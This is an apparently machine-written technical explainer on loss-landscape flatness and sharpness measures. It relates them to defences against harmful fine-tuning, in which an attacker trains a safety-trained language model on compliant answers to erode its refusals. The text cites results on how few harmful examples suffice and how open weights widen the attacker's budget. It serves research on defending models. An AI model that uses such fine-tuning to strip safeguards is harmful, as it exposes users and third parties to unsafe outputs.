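# Flatness of the loss landscape and the robustness of generative models

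## Loss, gradients, curvature and harmful fine-tuning

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images or other data resembling its training data. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a small language model today has several billion of them. Training changes the parameters step by step to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on a given set of examples. The loss landscape is the loss pictured as a surface over all possible parameter settings, higher where the model does worse. A small change to the parameters changes the loss much more where this surface is steep than where it is flat.

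A model in a flat, low-loss region should keep working after someone rounds its parameters or trains it a little further. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a modest amount of further training can undo this, and several groups have recently tried to use flatness to prevent it. If the developer could place the model where the loss on harmful data is nearly flat, that further training would have only small gradients to follow. It is not settled how much protection this gives, especially when the loss is only partly flat.

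### The losses of language models and diffusion models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss depends on how much of that probability went to the correct next token. For a prompt x and a target answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, write the standard loss as

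L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the trainable parameters, on which the probabilities p depend. This is next-token cross-entropy. A correct token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. Nothing in the formula requires the target answer to be a good one.

A diffusion model, the usual design for image generators, instead learns to predict the noise added to an image. Training takes a clean image x₀, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them as √a·x₀ + √(1−a)·ε, where a is a randomly chosen number between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the clean image). The network receives the mixture and the noise level and predicts ε. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, averaged over images, noise levels and draws of noise. To make a picture, the trained model starts with pure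 noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts.

### Gradient descent

Gradient descent lowers both losses. Take a model with one parameter w and the loss L(w) = (w − 3)². At w = 5, the loss and its slope are both 4. Because the slope is positive, the loss falls as w decreases, so gradient descent subtracts the slope times a chosen step size (or learning rate) from w. With a step size of 0.1, the first step takes w to 4.6 and the loss to 2.56. The second takes w to 4.28 and the loss to 1.64. The steps get shorter as the slope shrinks, and w approaches 3.

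With billions of parameters, the slope becomes the gradient, a list with one slope per parameter. Each update subtracts the gradient times the step size η from the parameters: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). For small steps, one update lowers the loss by about η times the squared length of the gradient. At the same step size, a gradient one tenth as long therefore lowers the loss by about one hundredth as much, and much of the case for flatness as a defence depends on this relationship.

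Calculating the gradient over a whole data set takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes a noisy estimate of it from a small random batch of examples at each step. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 examples in batches of 10 for 20 epochs (passes through the data), or 2,000 steps. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, and AdamW, a relative of SGD that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so the rule about a tenth of the slope holds only loosely for it.

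### Curvature and the Hessian

Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes from place to place. In the one-parameter example it is 2 everywhere. At a constant slope of 4, moving a distance of 0.4 in the first step would have lowered the loss by 1.6, but the slope became less steep along the way and the loss fell by only 1.44. The difference of 0.16 is half the curvature times the square of the distance. Curvature also limits the step size. Here, any step size above 1 carries w past the minimum to a point where the loss is higher than before.

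With two parameters, the curvature can differ by direction. Let L(u, v) = 50u² + ½v², which is a long valley with steep walls along u and a gentle floor along v. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, here with rows (100, 0) and (0, 1). Its diagonal entries are the curvatures along u and v. The other two entries give the change in the slope along one parameter as the other parameter moves. They are zero here, but in a real network they are mostly nonzero, so the direction of greatest curvature involves many parameters at once. The condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, which is 100 here.

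From u = v = 1 with a step size of 0.01, the first step brings u to exactly 0 but v only to 0.99, and v takes 69 steps in total to fall by half. Larger steps don't help much, because u diverges when the step size exceeds 0.02. A large condition number therefore makes the minimum slow to reach. But the first step alone cut the loss from 50.5 to 0.49, because the starting point was steep. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that, against defences that rely on the condition number alone, harmful training can still make fast progress if the gradient is large where it starts.

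At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero and the curvature determines how quickly the loss rises nearby. The gradient can also be close to zero on a plateau where the loss is high. People use the word "flat" for both low-curvature minima and plateaus. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature, would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion parameters, so researchers estimate the properties they need instead of computing the full matrix.

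### Safety training and the harmful loss

After its first round of training, on large amounts of text, a language model will continue almost any text, even if that means answering a harmful request. Developers then train it to refuse such requests. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) lists the usual methods: instruction tuning, which trains the model on example answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it on people's preferences between answers; and Direct Preference Optimization, a simpler way to train on preferences.

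The simplest form of the alignment loss is the cross-entropy on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the developer lowers it. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about bombs whose target answer is an apology and a refusal. The paper also describes a second data set, in which the target answer to a harmful request begins by agreeing to help. The cross-entropy on those pairs is the harmful loss.

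A model has a harmful loss even though no developer wants to lower it, because the model assigns some probability to every possible answer, including compliant answers to harmful requests. The harmful loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of a compliant answer. Because the probabilities of all answers add up to one, training that makes refusals more likely makes compliance less likely and raises the harmful loss. An attacker can reverse this with the same gradient descent that the developer used, by supplying compliant answers as the targets. This is called harmful fine-tuning, and the gradient it follows is the harmful gradient.

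In the *Booster* experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a safety-trained Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on harmful data alone. The harmful loss dropped steeply on both the training examples and harmful examples the model had never seen. Training on SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, raised the harmful loss slightly. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by largely the same group (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), reports that the alignment loss rises as the share of harmful data grows. So the model loses its refusals and regains its harmful answers in the same training run, and a defence can target either process.

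### Who runs the training

In a fine-tuning service, the user uploads examples and the provider trains and hosts the customised model. As Huang and colleagues explain in the survey, the user controls only the data. The provider picks the training algorithm, step size and number of epochs, and may filter the upload. Typically a fraction p of the examples is harmful and the rest belong to an ordinary task. Huang and colleagues consider careless data collection a more common source of harmful examples than malice, though a deliberate attacker might want to expose the provider to legal liability. Providers do not normally repeat the safety training after each job, since this would cost too much and could make the model worse at the task the user paid for.

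The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download and train them. An attacker can use purely harmful data and choose every setting, so the developer can intervene only before release. To imitate such an attacker, Nguyen and colleagues tested their defended model with step sizes spanning a 200-fold range and with 5 to 100 epochs of training.

A service provider can cap the attack budget, meaning the amount of data, number of steps and step size used for harmful training, whereas an attacker with public weights sets it themselves. In the survey's experiments, a small step size of 10⁻⁵ was enough to learn the user's task while limiting the rise in harmful answers. A defence that only slows harmful training might therefore work well in a service but fail once the weights are public.

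### How much harmful data it takes

Researchers in this area mostly report two numbers, both measured after fine-tuning. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model (a classifier trained to spot unsafe text) flags as harmful. Fine-tuning accuracy is accuracy on the user's legitimate task. Both are necessary because a model that produced only gibberish would have a very low harmful score.

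Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, safety-trained but with no special defence, on 1,000 examples built around GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The harmful score was 2.05% with clean data, 10.68% when 5% of the data (50 examples) was harmful, and 27.85% when 25% was harmful. Accuracy on the mathematics fell only from 12.23% to 10.53% over the same range. Huang and colleagues measured a larger increase on SST2, a set of film reviews, where the harmful score rose from 1.3% with clean data to 21.9% with 5% harmful data and 61.7% with 20%. Accuracy on the reviews stayed above 90% at every harmful share, so in both experiments a provider who monitored only accuracy would have missed the rise in harmful score.

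These scores are hard to compare across papers. With the same base model, SST2 task and 20% of harmful data, the *Antibody* experiments of Nguyen and colleagues gave a score of 36.29%, compared with 61.7% in *Booster*. The *Antibody* runs used batches of 16, so they took about 1,250 steps, compared with 2,000 in *Booster*, which may partly explain the difference. *Antibody* also used 699 test prompts, while *Booster* used 1,000.

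An attacker may need fewer than 50 harmful examples. Asif and Amiri trained the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just ten synthetic harmful examples, and its refusals eroded quickly, along with the internal activity patterns that support them. According to the survey, entirely benign data can also weaken refusals, although the effect was small in the clean runs above.

### Two losses, two kinds of flatness

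A model can be at a flat minimum of its own loss (the one its developer trained it to lower) without being on a plateau of the harmful loss (a region where that loss is high and its gradient small), and vice versa. The flat minimum lets good behaviour survive small changes to the parameters, while the plateau leaves harmful training little slope to follow.

In a simple example, the model has one parameter, z. It complies with a harmful request with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and otherwise refuses. The loss on refusals is then log(1 + eᶻ), and the harmful loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The refusal loss is nearly flat and close to zero when z is very negative, bends upwards around z = 0, and then rises almost linearly. The harmful loss is its mirror image, falling almost linearly and then levelling out near zero as z increases.

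If the safety-trained model is at z = −5, it complies 0.7% of the time. The refusal loss there is 0.007, and its slope is also 0.007. Shifting z by 1 in either direction keeps compliance below 2%, so the refusal loss is very flat around this point. The harmful loss at the same point is 5.007, with a slope of −0.993. Six steps of size 1 down that slope make the model more likely than not to comply. Both losses have the same curvature at z = −5, about 0.0066, so measuring curvature alone would not reveal the difference between them.

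A real network has many parameters, but the one-parameter example suggests why ordinary safety training gives so little protection. As a function of z, cross-entropy is steepest where the model gives the target answer the lowest probability. To get a plateau, the developer has to make z barely respond to changes in the network's parameters. Suppose a unit change in the parameters shifts z by only 0.1. The harmful gradient is then ten times smaller, and with the same step size z moves a hundred times more slowly. Plotted against the parameters, the loss is now nearly flat at about 5.

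In *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues aim for a flat region of this kind, reasoning that small gradients on harmful data make the attack less effective. But the flat region does not stop an attacker who can take a hundred times as many steps or make each step a hundred times larger. It may also end a short distance from the model's weights.

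## How flatness is defined and measured

Researchers have proposed several measures of flatness, and the same model can be flat by one and sharp by another. The idea dates back to 1997, when Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameters where the error stays roughly constant. In 2016, Nitish Keskar and colleagues instead defined flatness by the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the minimum. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces both definitions to the same argument. If small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss, each parameter can be specified with fewer digits, and a model with a shorter description should be less prone to overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones.

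Sharpness depends on the choice of loss as well as on the model, as the example of the refusal and harmful losses showed. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how removing one training example would change a model's loss on a separate validation set. It bounds the error of these estimates using the highest validation loss near the model's parameters, so it measures sharpness on the validation loss rather than the training loss.

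### The largest curvature and the total curvature

In the valley L(u, v) = 50u² + ½v² from the previous section, the two curvatures, 100 and 1, are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions that includes the most and least curved. The largest eigenvalue, here 100, is the most common measure of sharpness. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 2 divided by this eigenvalue, which is why the limit in the valley is 0.02. Another common measure is the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, which is 101 here. The trace also equals the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, and dividing it by the number of parameters gives the mean curvature.

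Software can multiply the Hessian of a large network by a chosen vector without writing out the full matrix. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with the vector, and differentiates the result. This Hessian-vector product takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

Power iteration uses these products to find the largest eigenvalue. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. In the valley, without rescaling, the vector (1, 1) becomes (100, 1) after one multiplication and (10,000, 1) after two, so it soon points almost exactly along u. If the two largest eigenvalues are close together, the vector takes much longer to line up.

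Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of the Hessian H by drawing a vector z whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability and computing zᵀHz. With two parameters, the result is the trace plus twice the off-diagonal entry if the two signs agree, or minus twice that entry if they differ. Over many draws, the off-diagonal part averages toward zero, so the mean result approaches the trace.

Both methods are hard to use on language models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that finding the largest eigenvalue can take hundreds of iterations and may still fail. The fast attention code in modern language models (attention relates the tokens of a text to one another) also usually does not support the second round of differentiation. Most studies have therefore used networks of around ten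 million parameters. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers*, a 2026 paper on the design of language models, gets around the second problem by using a plainer version of the attention code for its measurements. It also uses the same batches of text for every model, so that differences between batches are not mistaken for differences in sharpness.

Kalra and colleagues propose critical sharpness, a substitute that takes less compute. They try the optimiser's next update at different step sizes to find the smallest one that raises the loss. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by that step size. For the loss (w − 3)², step sizes above 1 raise the loss, so the critical sharpness is 2, the same as the curvature. The search takes five or six forward passes, which are runs of the model without gradient calculation, and they used it on models with up to seven billion parameters.

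With more than one parameter, critical sharpness can be far below the largest eigenvalue. At u = v = 1 in the valley, almost all of the gradient points along u, and the critical sharpness is 99.99. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 takes u to zero. The gradient then points along v, and the critical sharpness drops to 1, although the valley's walls are as steep as before. Critical sharpness helps predict what the next update will do, but it doesn't describe the curvature in other directions.

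Kalra and colleagues also define a relative version, which measures the curvature of one loss along the updates made to minimize another. They use it to track the loss from a model's original training while they fine-tune the model on something else. The same calculation could in principle track the refusal loss during harmful fine-tuning.

The eigenvalue and the trace describe the loss only at an infinitely small distance from the current parameters. They also leave out the slope, which is why curvature did not distinguish the refusal loss from the harmful loss in the one-parameter example.

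### Random noise

A more direct approach is to add random noise to the parameters and see how much the loss rises on average. If the noise in each parameter is independent with standard deviation σ, then for small σ

average of L(θ + noise) − L(θ) ≈ ½σ² · trace(H).

The gradient cancels out because the noise goes uphill as often as downhill. For small noise, the method is therefore another way to estimate the trace, but it requires only forward passes. With larger noise, it also measures the shape of the loss further away, which no calculation at a single point can do.

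Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, chose this measure to help predict how well a fine-tuned language model will perform before the full training run. They considered estimates of the Hessian trace too unstable and too computationally demanding for large models. Their system trains the model for 100 steps, adds Gaussian noise to the parameters several times and averages the rise in the fine-tuning loss. This takes 0.8 to 1.4 minutes for a data set of 2,500 to 5,000 examples. A separate predictor combines the result with 23 other features of the data and the short run.

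Luo and colleagues tested the system on more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model. Its predictions were typically off by about 1.5 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Flatness and the stability of the loss during the first 100 steps influenced the predictions most.

This makes the noise measure useful for forecasting, but it does not establish that flatness caused the successful runs to succeed. In one failed run that Luo and colleagues examine, the flatness score was 0.41, compared with about 0.6 in successful runs. That run also had a very unstable loss and data full of near-duplicates. Luo and colleagues lowered the step size, changed the optimiser's settings and cleaned the data all at once, so any of these changes might have been responsible for the rise in the MMLU score from 20.2% to 48.7%.

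Adding random noise to a model's parameters can also show how well a behaviour persists. The VISAGE safety score, which a later section describes, is based on a model's refusals after such changes.

### The worst nearby loss and SAM

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, uses the worst change instead of the average one. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, define sharpness as

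max over ‖ε‖ ≤ r of L(θ + ε), minus L(θ),

where ε is a change to the parameters and ‖ε‖ its length. All the changes no longer than r form a ball around the current parameters, and the measure is the largest rise in loss anywhere in that ball. At a minimum it is about ½r² times the largest eigenvalue. With r = 0.1 at the bottom of the valley, the largest rise is 0.5, which occurs straight up one of the steep walls.

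Finding the highest point in a ball with billions of dimensions is a hard optimisation problem in itself. SAM instead assumes that the loss is roughly linear within the ball, in which case the highest point lies a distance r away in the direction of the gradient. Each update then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and compute the gradient g of its loss at the current parameters θ.
2. Move uphill to θ + r·g/‖g‖.
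3. Compute the gradient g′ of the same batch's loss at this new point.
4. Return to θ and take the step with g′ instead of g, so that θ ← θ − ηg′.

At u = v = 1 in the valley, the gradient is (100, 1). With r = 0.05, the uphill move leads to about (1.05, 1.0005), where the gradient is about (105, 1.0005). SAM's step is therefore 5% larger than an ordinary gradient step along the steep direction, but only 0.05% larger along the gentle direction. In a landscape with many minima, this extra push away from steep walls should make it harder for training to settle in a sharp minimum.

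Each SAM update needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the computation, so Foret and colleagues allowed training without SAM to run for twice as many epochs. SAM still did better, in one case reducing an image classifier's test error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 2.2% to 1.6%. A radius of 0.05 worked well across their experiments.

The four steps omit part of the exact gradient of SAM's objective. Because the uphill move depends on θ, that gradient has further terms that involve the Hessian. Foret and colleagues dropped these terms to save time. When they included them in a first experiment, the results unexpectedly got worse, which suggests that SAM's success may not come only from minimising its stated objective.

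### The largest nearby fall

An attacker wants the harmful loss to fall, so the size of a possible rise matters little. The safety version of sharpness is therefore one-sided and compares the current loss with the lowest one nearby:

L(θ) − min over ‖ε‖ ≤ r of L(θ + ε).

This can't be negative, because the ball includes the current parameters. It is zero only if no other point in the ball has a lower loss.

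For a small radius, a change ε alters the loss by about g·ε, the dot product of the gradient and the change. The dot product is most negative when ε points directly against the gradient and has the full length r. It is then −r‖g‖, so

one-sided sharpness ≈ r‖g‖.

A single gradient is enough to estimate it. The estimate leaves out curvature, which contributes at most about ½r² times the largest upward or downward curvature.

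In the one-parameter example, the safety-trained model was at z = −5. Moving z by up to 1 raises its refusal loss by at most 0.011 but can lower its harmful loss by as much as 0.989, which the estimate r‖g‖ puts at 0.993. If a unit change in the parameter shifts z by only 0.1, the harmful loss can fall by at most 0.099 within a radius of 1, but by 0.989 within a radius of 10. A one-sided sharpness therefore means little without the radius and some idea of how far an attacker can move the parameters.

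One-sided sharpness also means little without the loss itself. At z = 5, the model complies 99.3% of the time, and its harmful loss can fall by only 0.004 within a distance of 1 because it is already close to zero. By this measure alone, a model that answers almost every harmful request would count as extremely flat. A plateau also requires the harmful loss to be high, so researchers who use one-sided sharpness as a training penalty need something else to keep that loss high, as a later section explains.

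The gradient can also be misleadingly small. At the top of a hill or at a saddle point, it is zero even though the loss decreases in at least one direction. On a plateau with a nearby edge, the estimate r‖g‖ stays close to zero even when the ball of radius r extends past the edge and the loss drops sharply there. The estimate is most reliable for small steps, but harmful fine-tuning can take thousands of them.

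The table compares the measures at two points in the valley L(u, v) = 50u² + ½v². One is the minimum at (0, 0), and the other is on the valley floor at (0, 1), where the loss slopes gently down towards the minimum. Measures that need a distance use 0.1.

| Measure | At (0, 0) | At (0, 1) | Main cost in a large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 100 | Up to hundreds of Hessian-vector products |
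| Trace | 101 | 101 | One Hessian-vector product per random vector |
| Mean rise for a step in a random direction | 0.25 | 0.25 | One forward pass per draw |
| Largest rise | 0.5 | 0.505 | One gradient and a forward pass, for an estimate |
| Largest fall (one-sided sharpness) | 0 | 0.095 | One gradient, for an estimate |

Only the one-sided measure clearly distinguishes the minimum from the slope, so curvature and noise don't reliably show whether a model is on a plateau of the harmful loss.

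### Average and worst directions

The mean rise and the largest rise are similar in size when a model has two parameters, but they can differ greatly when it has many. Suppose a model with a million parameters is at a minimum where one direction has a curvature of 100 and all the others are perfectly flat. A step of length 1 along the steep direction raises the loss by 50. A step of the same length in a random direction typically moves only about 0.001 along the steep one, because it is spread over a million dimensions. The mean rise is therefore 0.00005, a million times smaller than the largest.

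The flat directions in a real network are never perfectly flat, which makes the steep one even harder to detect from the trace. If each flat direction has a curvature of just 0.001, together they contribute 1,000 to the trace, while the steep direction contributes 100. Most of the mean rise in loss then comes from directions along which the loss barely changes.

Slopes are even harder to detect with noise. At z = −5 in the one-parameter model, moving by 1 in one direction lowers the harmful loss by 0.989 and moving by 1 in the other raises it by 0.996, so the average change is a rise of 0.004. By the noise measure, the harmful loss is almost perfectly flat, even though gradient descent needs only six steps to overcome the refusals.

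The right measure depends on what will happen to the model. Rounding the parameters to fewer digits resembles adding random noise, so the mean rise in loss under such noise is a sensible guide to the damage. Harmful fine-tuning follows the gradient of the loss on harmful data, and in a model with billions of parameters, random noise will practically never point in that direction. A safety-trained model that withstands a lot of noise may therefore still be very easy to fine-tune for harmful behavior.

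The largest rise in the refusal loss can occur in a direction that no realistic training run would take, in which case it exaggerates how fragile the refusals are.

### The rescaling objection

A more basic problem is that all of these measures depend on the scale of the parameters, and parameters of many scales can produce the same function. Many networks use rectifiers (ReLUs), units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights into a layer of rectifiers by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 does not change the network's output for any input.

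The smallest example has two weights, a and b. The model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and training should make the product equal to 1, so the loss is L = ½(ab − 1)². Where ab = 1, the loss is zero and the Hessian has the rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). One eigenvalue is zero, so the largest eigenvalue equals the trace, a² + b². This is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to b raises the loss to 0.005 at the first point and 0.5 at the second. The second model is much sharper by every measure so far except the one-sided one, even though both models give the same answer to every input.

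Dinh and colleagues proved that, at any minimum of a rectifier network with a nonzero Hessian, rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. In deeper networks, it can enlarge many eigenvalues at once. Rescaling can also increase the worst-case rise in loss within a ball around the minimum, by making the first layer so small that the ball includes a point where that layer is entirely zero and the network gives the same output for every input. The original 1997 idea, as Dinh and colleagues interpret it, fails because the region of nearly constant error around any minimum has infinite volume, which makes all minima equally flat.

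Since the rescaled model does exactly as well on new data as the original, flatness alone can't explain why some models generalise. A comparison of flatness between two models may partly reflect how their weights are scaled. The objection doesn't show that ordinary training produces such uneven scales, and Dinh and colleagues accept that the minima that generalised well in earlier experiments tended to be flatter.

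Gradients also change under rescaling, so the objection applies to plateaus too. Suppose a harmful loss had the form ½(ab − 1)² and the safety-trained model had ab = 0.01. At (a, b) = (0.1, 0.1), the loss is 0.49 and the gradient has length 0.14. At (1, 0.01), the model's function and loss are the same, but the gradient has length 0.99. One small step of gradient descent lowers the loss about 50 times as much at the second point. Part of an apparent plateau can therefore come from how the parameters are scaled rather than from the model's behaviour. LoRA has the same freedom of scale because it stores its added parameters as the product of two matrices.

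The usual fix is to measure each change relative to the size of the parameter. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the absolute values of its two parameters. In the two-weight example, every entry becomes 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the trace is 2 at both points. The noise version changes each weight by a random percentage instead of a random amount. *Momentum Streams* makes a related correction before plotting the loss along a random direction, scaling each block of the direction to match the size of the corresponding block of the model's weights.

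This removes the effect of rescaling, but other changes to a network's parameters can also leave its function unchanged. Cheng and colleagues treat insensitivity to scale as desirable, but not as proof that a measure is sound.

The local learning coefficient, from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, avoids the problem in another way. It describes how quickly the volume of nearby parameters with a loss within δ of the minimum shrinks as δ approaches zero. In the two-weight example, the low-loss region is a strip along the curve ab = 1, and its width is proportional to the square root of δ. The coefficient is the exponent, ½. The strip is narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but the exponent is the same. However, the coefficient is also the same for a gentle quadratic valley and a steep one. Researchers estimate it by sampling many nearby parameter settings with a noisy form of gradient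 descent, which takes much more computation than a few forward passes.

### Does sharpness predict generalisation?

Researchers mostly test these measures by checking whether flatter models generalise better, that is, whether their loss rises less from training data to new data. The results vary a lot between measures. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. Two measures that combined sharpness with the size of the weights scored 0.360 and 0.398, on a scale where 1 means that the measure ranks models in exactly the order of how well they generalise and 0 means no relationship.

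Cheng and colleagues got much better results by keeping sharpness and complexity as separate numbers. They trained image classifiers with many settings and looked at pairs in which one model was both flatter and less complex than the other. They counted how often that model still generalised worse, where guessing would be wrong about half the time.

For one network design, with complexity measured by the size of the weights, the scale-adjusted trace was wrong for 49.5% of pairs, no better than guessing. Replacing it with the mean rise in loss under large noise, with a standard deviation of half each weight's size, reduced the error to 3.4%. In another design, the trace and the largest eigenvalue were wrong for 61.0% and 59.0% of pairs, while their large-distance versions were wrong for 3.0% and 5.6%. The distance over which flatness was measured affected the error far more than the choice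 between the average and the worst direction.

Sharpness may not fully explain this. When Cheng and colleagues measured complexity by the size of the network's outputs, the ordinary trace was wrong for only 4.1% of pairs in the first design, and large noise reduced the error only to 1.5%. In another design, every combination they tried had an error of at least 27.7%. The experiments covered only image classifiers, so it is unclear how far the figures apply to language models.

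SAM's better test results are weaker evidence for flatness than they seem. Cheng and colleagues point out that a quantity can be worth reducing during training and still be a poor way to compare finished models. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied small two-layer networks and found three kinds of setting. In the first, flatness provably leads to generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest models generalise badly, and so do the models that sharpness-reducing training finds. In the third, some of the flattest models generalise badly, but sharpness-reducing training still finds models that generalise well.

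A defence against harmful fine-tuning needs the harmful loss to stay high and nearly level over the distance that an attacker can move the parameters, whether or not flatness explains generalisation. The large effect of distance in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues is probably the most relevant result here, because fine-tuning also moves the parameters a finite distance, and a small gradient of the harmful loss at the starting point may be a poor guide to the loss further along.

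## Why training stops short of zero loss and perfect flatness

A developer who wants a flat harmful loss has to train for it, and training rarely brings an objective to its lowest conceivable value. Some of the remaining loss comes from the data, and no model could remove it. The rest comes from noisy gradients, a limited number of steps of limited size, and conflicting objectives. A smaller step size or a larger batch helps with only some of these causes.

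### The entropy floor

Text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that after a certain opening the next token is A in 90% of cases and B in 10%. A model minimizes its average loss by predicting exactly those probabilities, and that minimum is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325, the entropy of the next token. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, so further training can reduce its loss by at most 0.368.

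*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the loss on a whole body of text in the same way. One part is the average entropy of the next token. The other measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only if they match exactly. More parameters or training data can reduce only the second part, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also points out.

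Nobody knows the true probabilities for web text, so researchers estimate the floor from scaling laws, which are formulas relating the loss to the size of the model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used the form

L(N) = E + A·N⁻ᶜ,

where N is the number of parameters in billions, E is the floor, and A and c are constants fitted to each family of models. They measured the losses of 77 public checkpoints (saved versions of models) and 98 small character-level ones on web text from August 2026. Their working value for E is 0.317 per byte of text, within a range of 0.260 to 0.334. If a token averages four bytes, 0.317 per byte is about 1.27 per token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.28 would have the same loss.

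The loss above this floor falls slowly with model size. The exponent c was between 0.191 and 0.313 for the public families, so halving the reducible loss takes roughly 9 to 38 times as many parameters. Part of the reducible loss reflects chance in a single training run, such as the random starting parameters and the order of the data. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged the predictions of separately trained models of the same size, the average had a lower loss than the individual models. This gain also shrinks as models grow, but more slowly than the rest of the reducible loss, so it makes up a growing share of what remains.

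The lowest loss a model can reach depends on how much context it has. For example, a reply to an email is easier to predict with the original email in view. Extra context never raises the average entropy of the next token, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that this entropy falls as a power law with context length. But some uncertainty would remain with any amount of context, because people choose different words in the same situation.

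Loss on refusals can also stay above zero, because a developer's examples may decline similar requests in many different wordings, and even a model that always refuses can't predict which wording comes next. A refusal loss above zero therefore doesn't mean that the model sometimes complies.

Diffusion models can't reach zero loss for a similar reason. Many combinations of clean image and noise could have produced the same noisy image, so the best prediction is an average over them. For example, suppose a one-pixel image has brightness x₀, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the noisy image is √a·x₀ + √(1−a)·ε, the best prediction of the noise ε has an average squared error of exactly a. This error approaches 1 for a nearly clean image, because a faint trace of noise looks just like a small difference in brightness.

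Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025) derived the floor of the diffusion loss for any data set in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*. For a model that predicts the clean image instead of the noise, the floor is the variance of the clean image given the noisy one, averaged over noisy images. It is positive unless there is no noise or the data set contains only one image, and it doesn't depend on the design of the network. A high loss at some noise level may therefore just mean that the floor is high there. They then used the gap between the actual loss and the floor to redesign the training schedule. Image quality, measured by the standard FID score, improved by 2% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and by 7% to 25% on ImageNet-64, a set of small pictures in many categories.

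### Minibatch noise

Even without an entropy floor, SGD at a constant step size usually settles above the minimum. Let x be the distance of one parameter from its best value, with the loss L = ½hx² and the curvature h. The gradient from a small batch is hx + ξ, where the noise ξ averages to zero and has variance v. With step size s, one update is

x ← (1 − sh)x − sξ.

The noise is independent of x, so the update multiplies the average of x² by (1 − sh)² and adds s²v. After many steps the shrinking and the noise balance, and the average of x² settles at a value M that satisfies

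M = (1 − sh)²M + s²v, which gives M = sv / (h(2 − sh)).

The average loss above the minimum is ½hM, or

sv / (2(2 − sh)).

When sh is much smaller than 2, this is about sv/4, so the curvature has almost no effect. In a steeper direction, the parameter stays closer to its best value, but the loss rises more per unit of distance, and these two effects nearly cancel.

With s = 0.01, v = 1 and h = 1, the excess loss is only about 0.0025 per direction. A model with 1,000 such directions has an excess of about 2.5, and further training at the same step size would not reduce it.

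Reducing the step size to 0.001 lowers the excess to 0.25, but x then takes about 690 steps to halve instead of 69. Developers therefore usually start with large steps and reduce them towards the end of training. Keeping the original step size and making the batch ten times as large lowers the excess by the same amount, because averaging over ten times as many examples divides the noise variance by ten. x still halves in about 69 steps, but each step takes ten times as much computation. If every batch contained the whole data set, v would be zero, and so would the excess.

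### Step-size limits and the edge of stability

Training also has to stop at some point, and by then the parameters may have hardly moved along the flattest directions, because the steepest direction limits the step size. At a step size of 0.01, training takes about 69,000 steps to cover half the distance to the minimum along a direction with a curvature of 0.001. At a distance of 1 from the minimum, such a direction adds only 0.0005 to the loss, but a million of them add 500.

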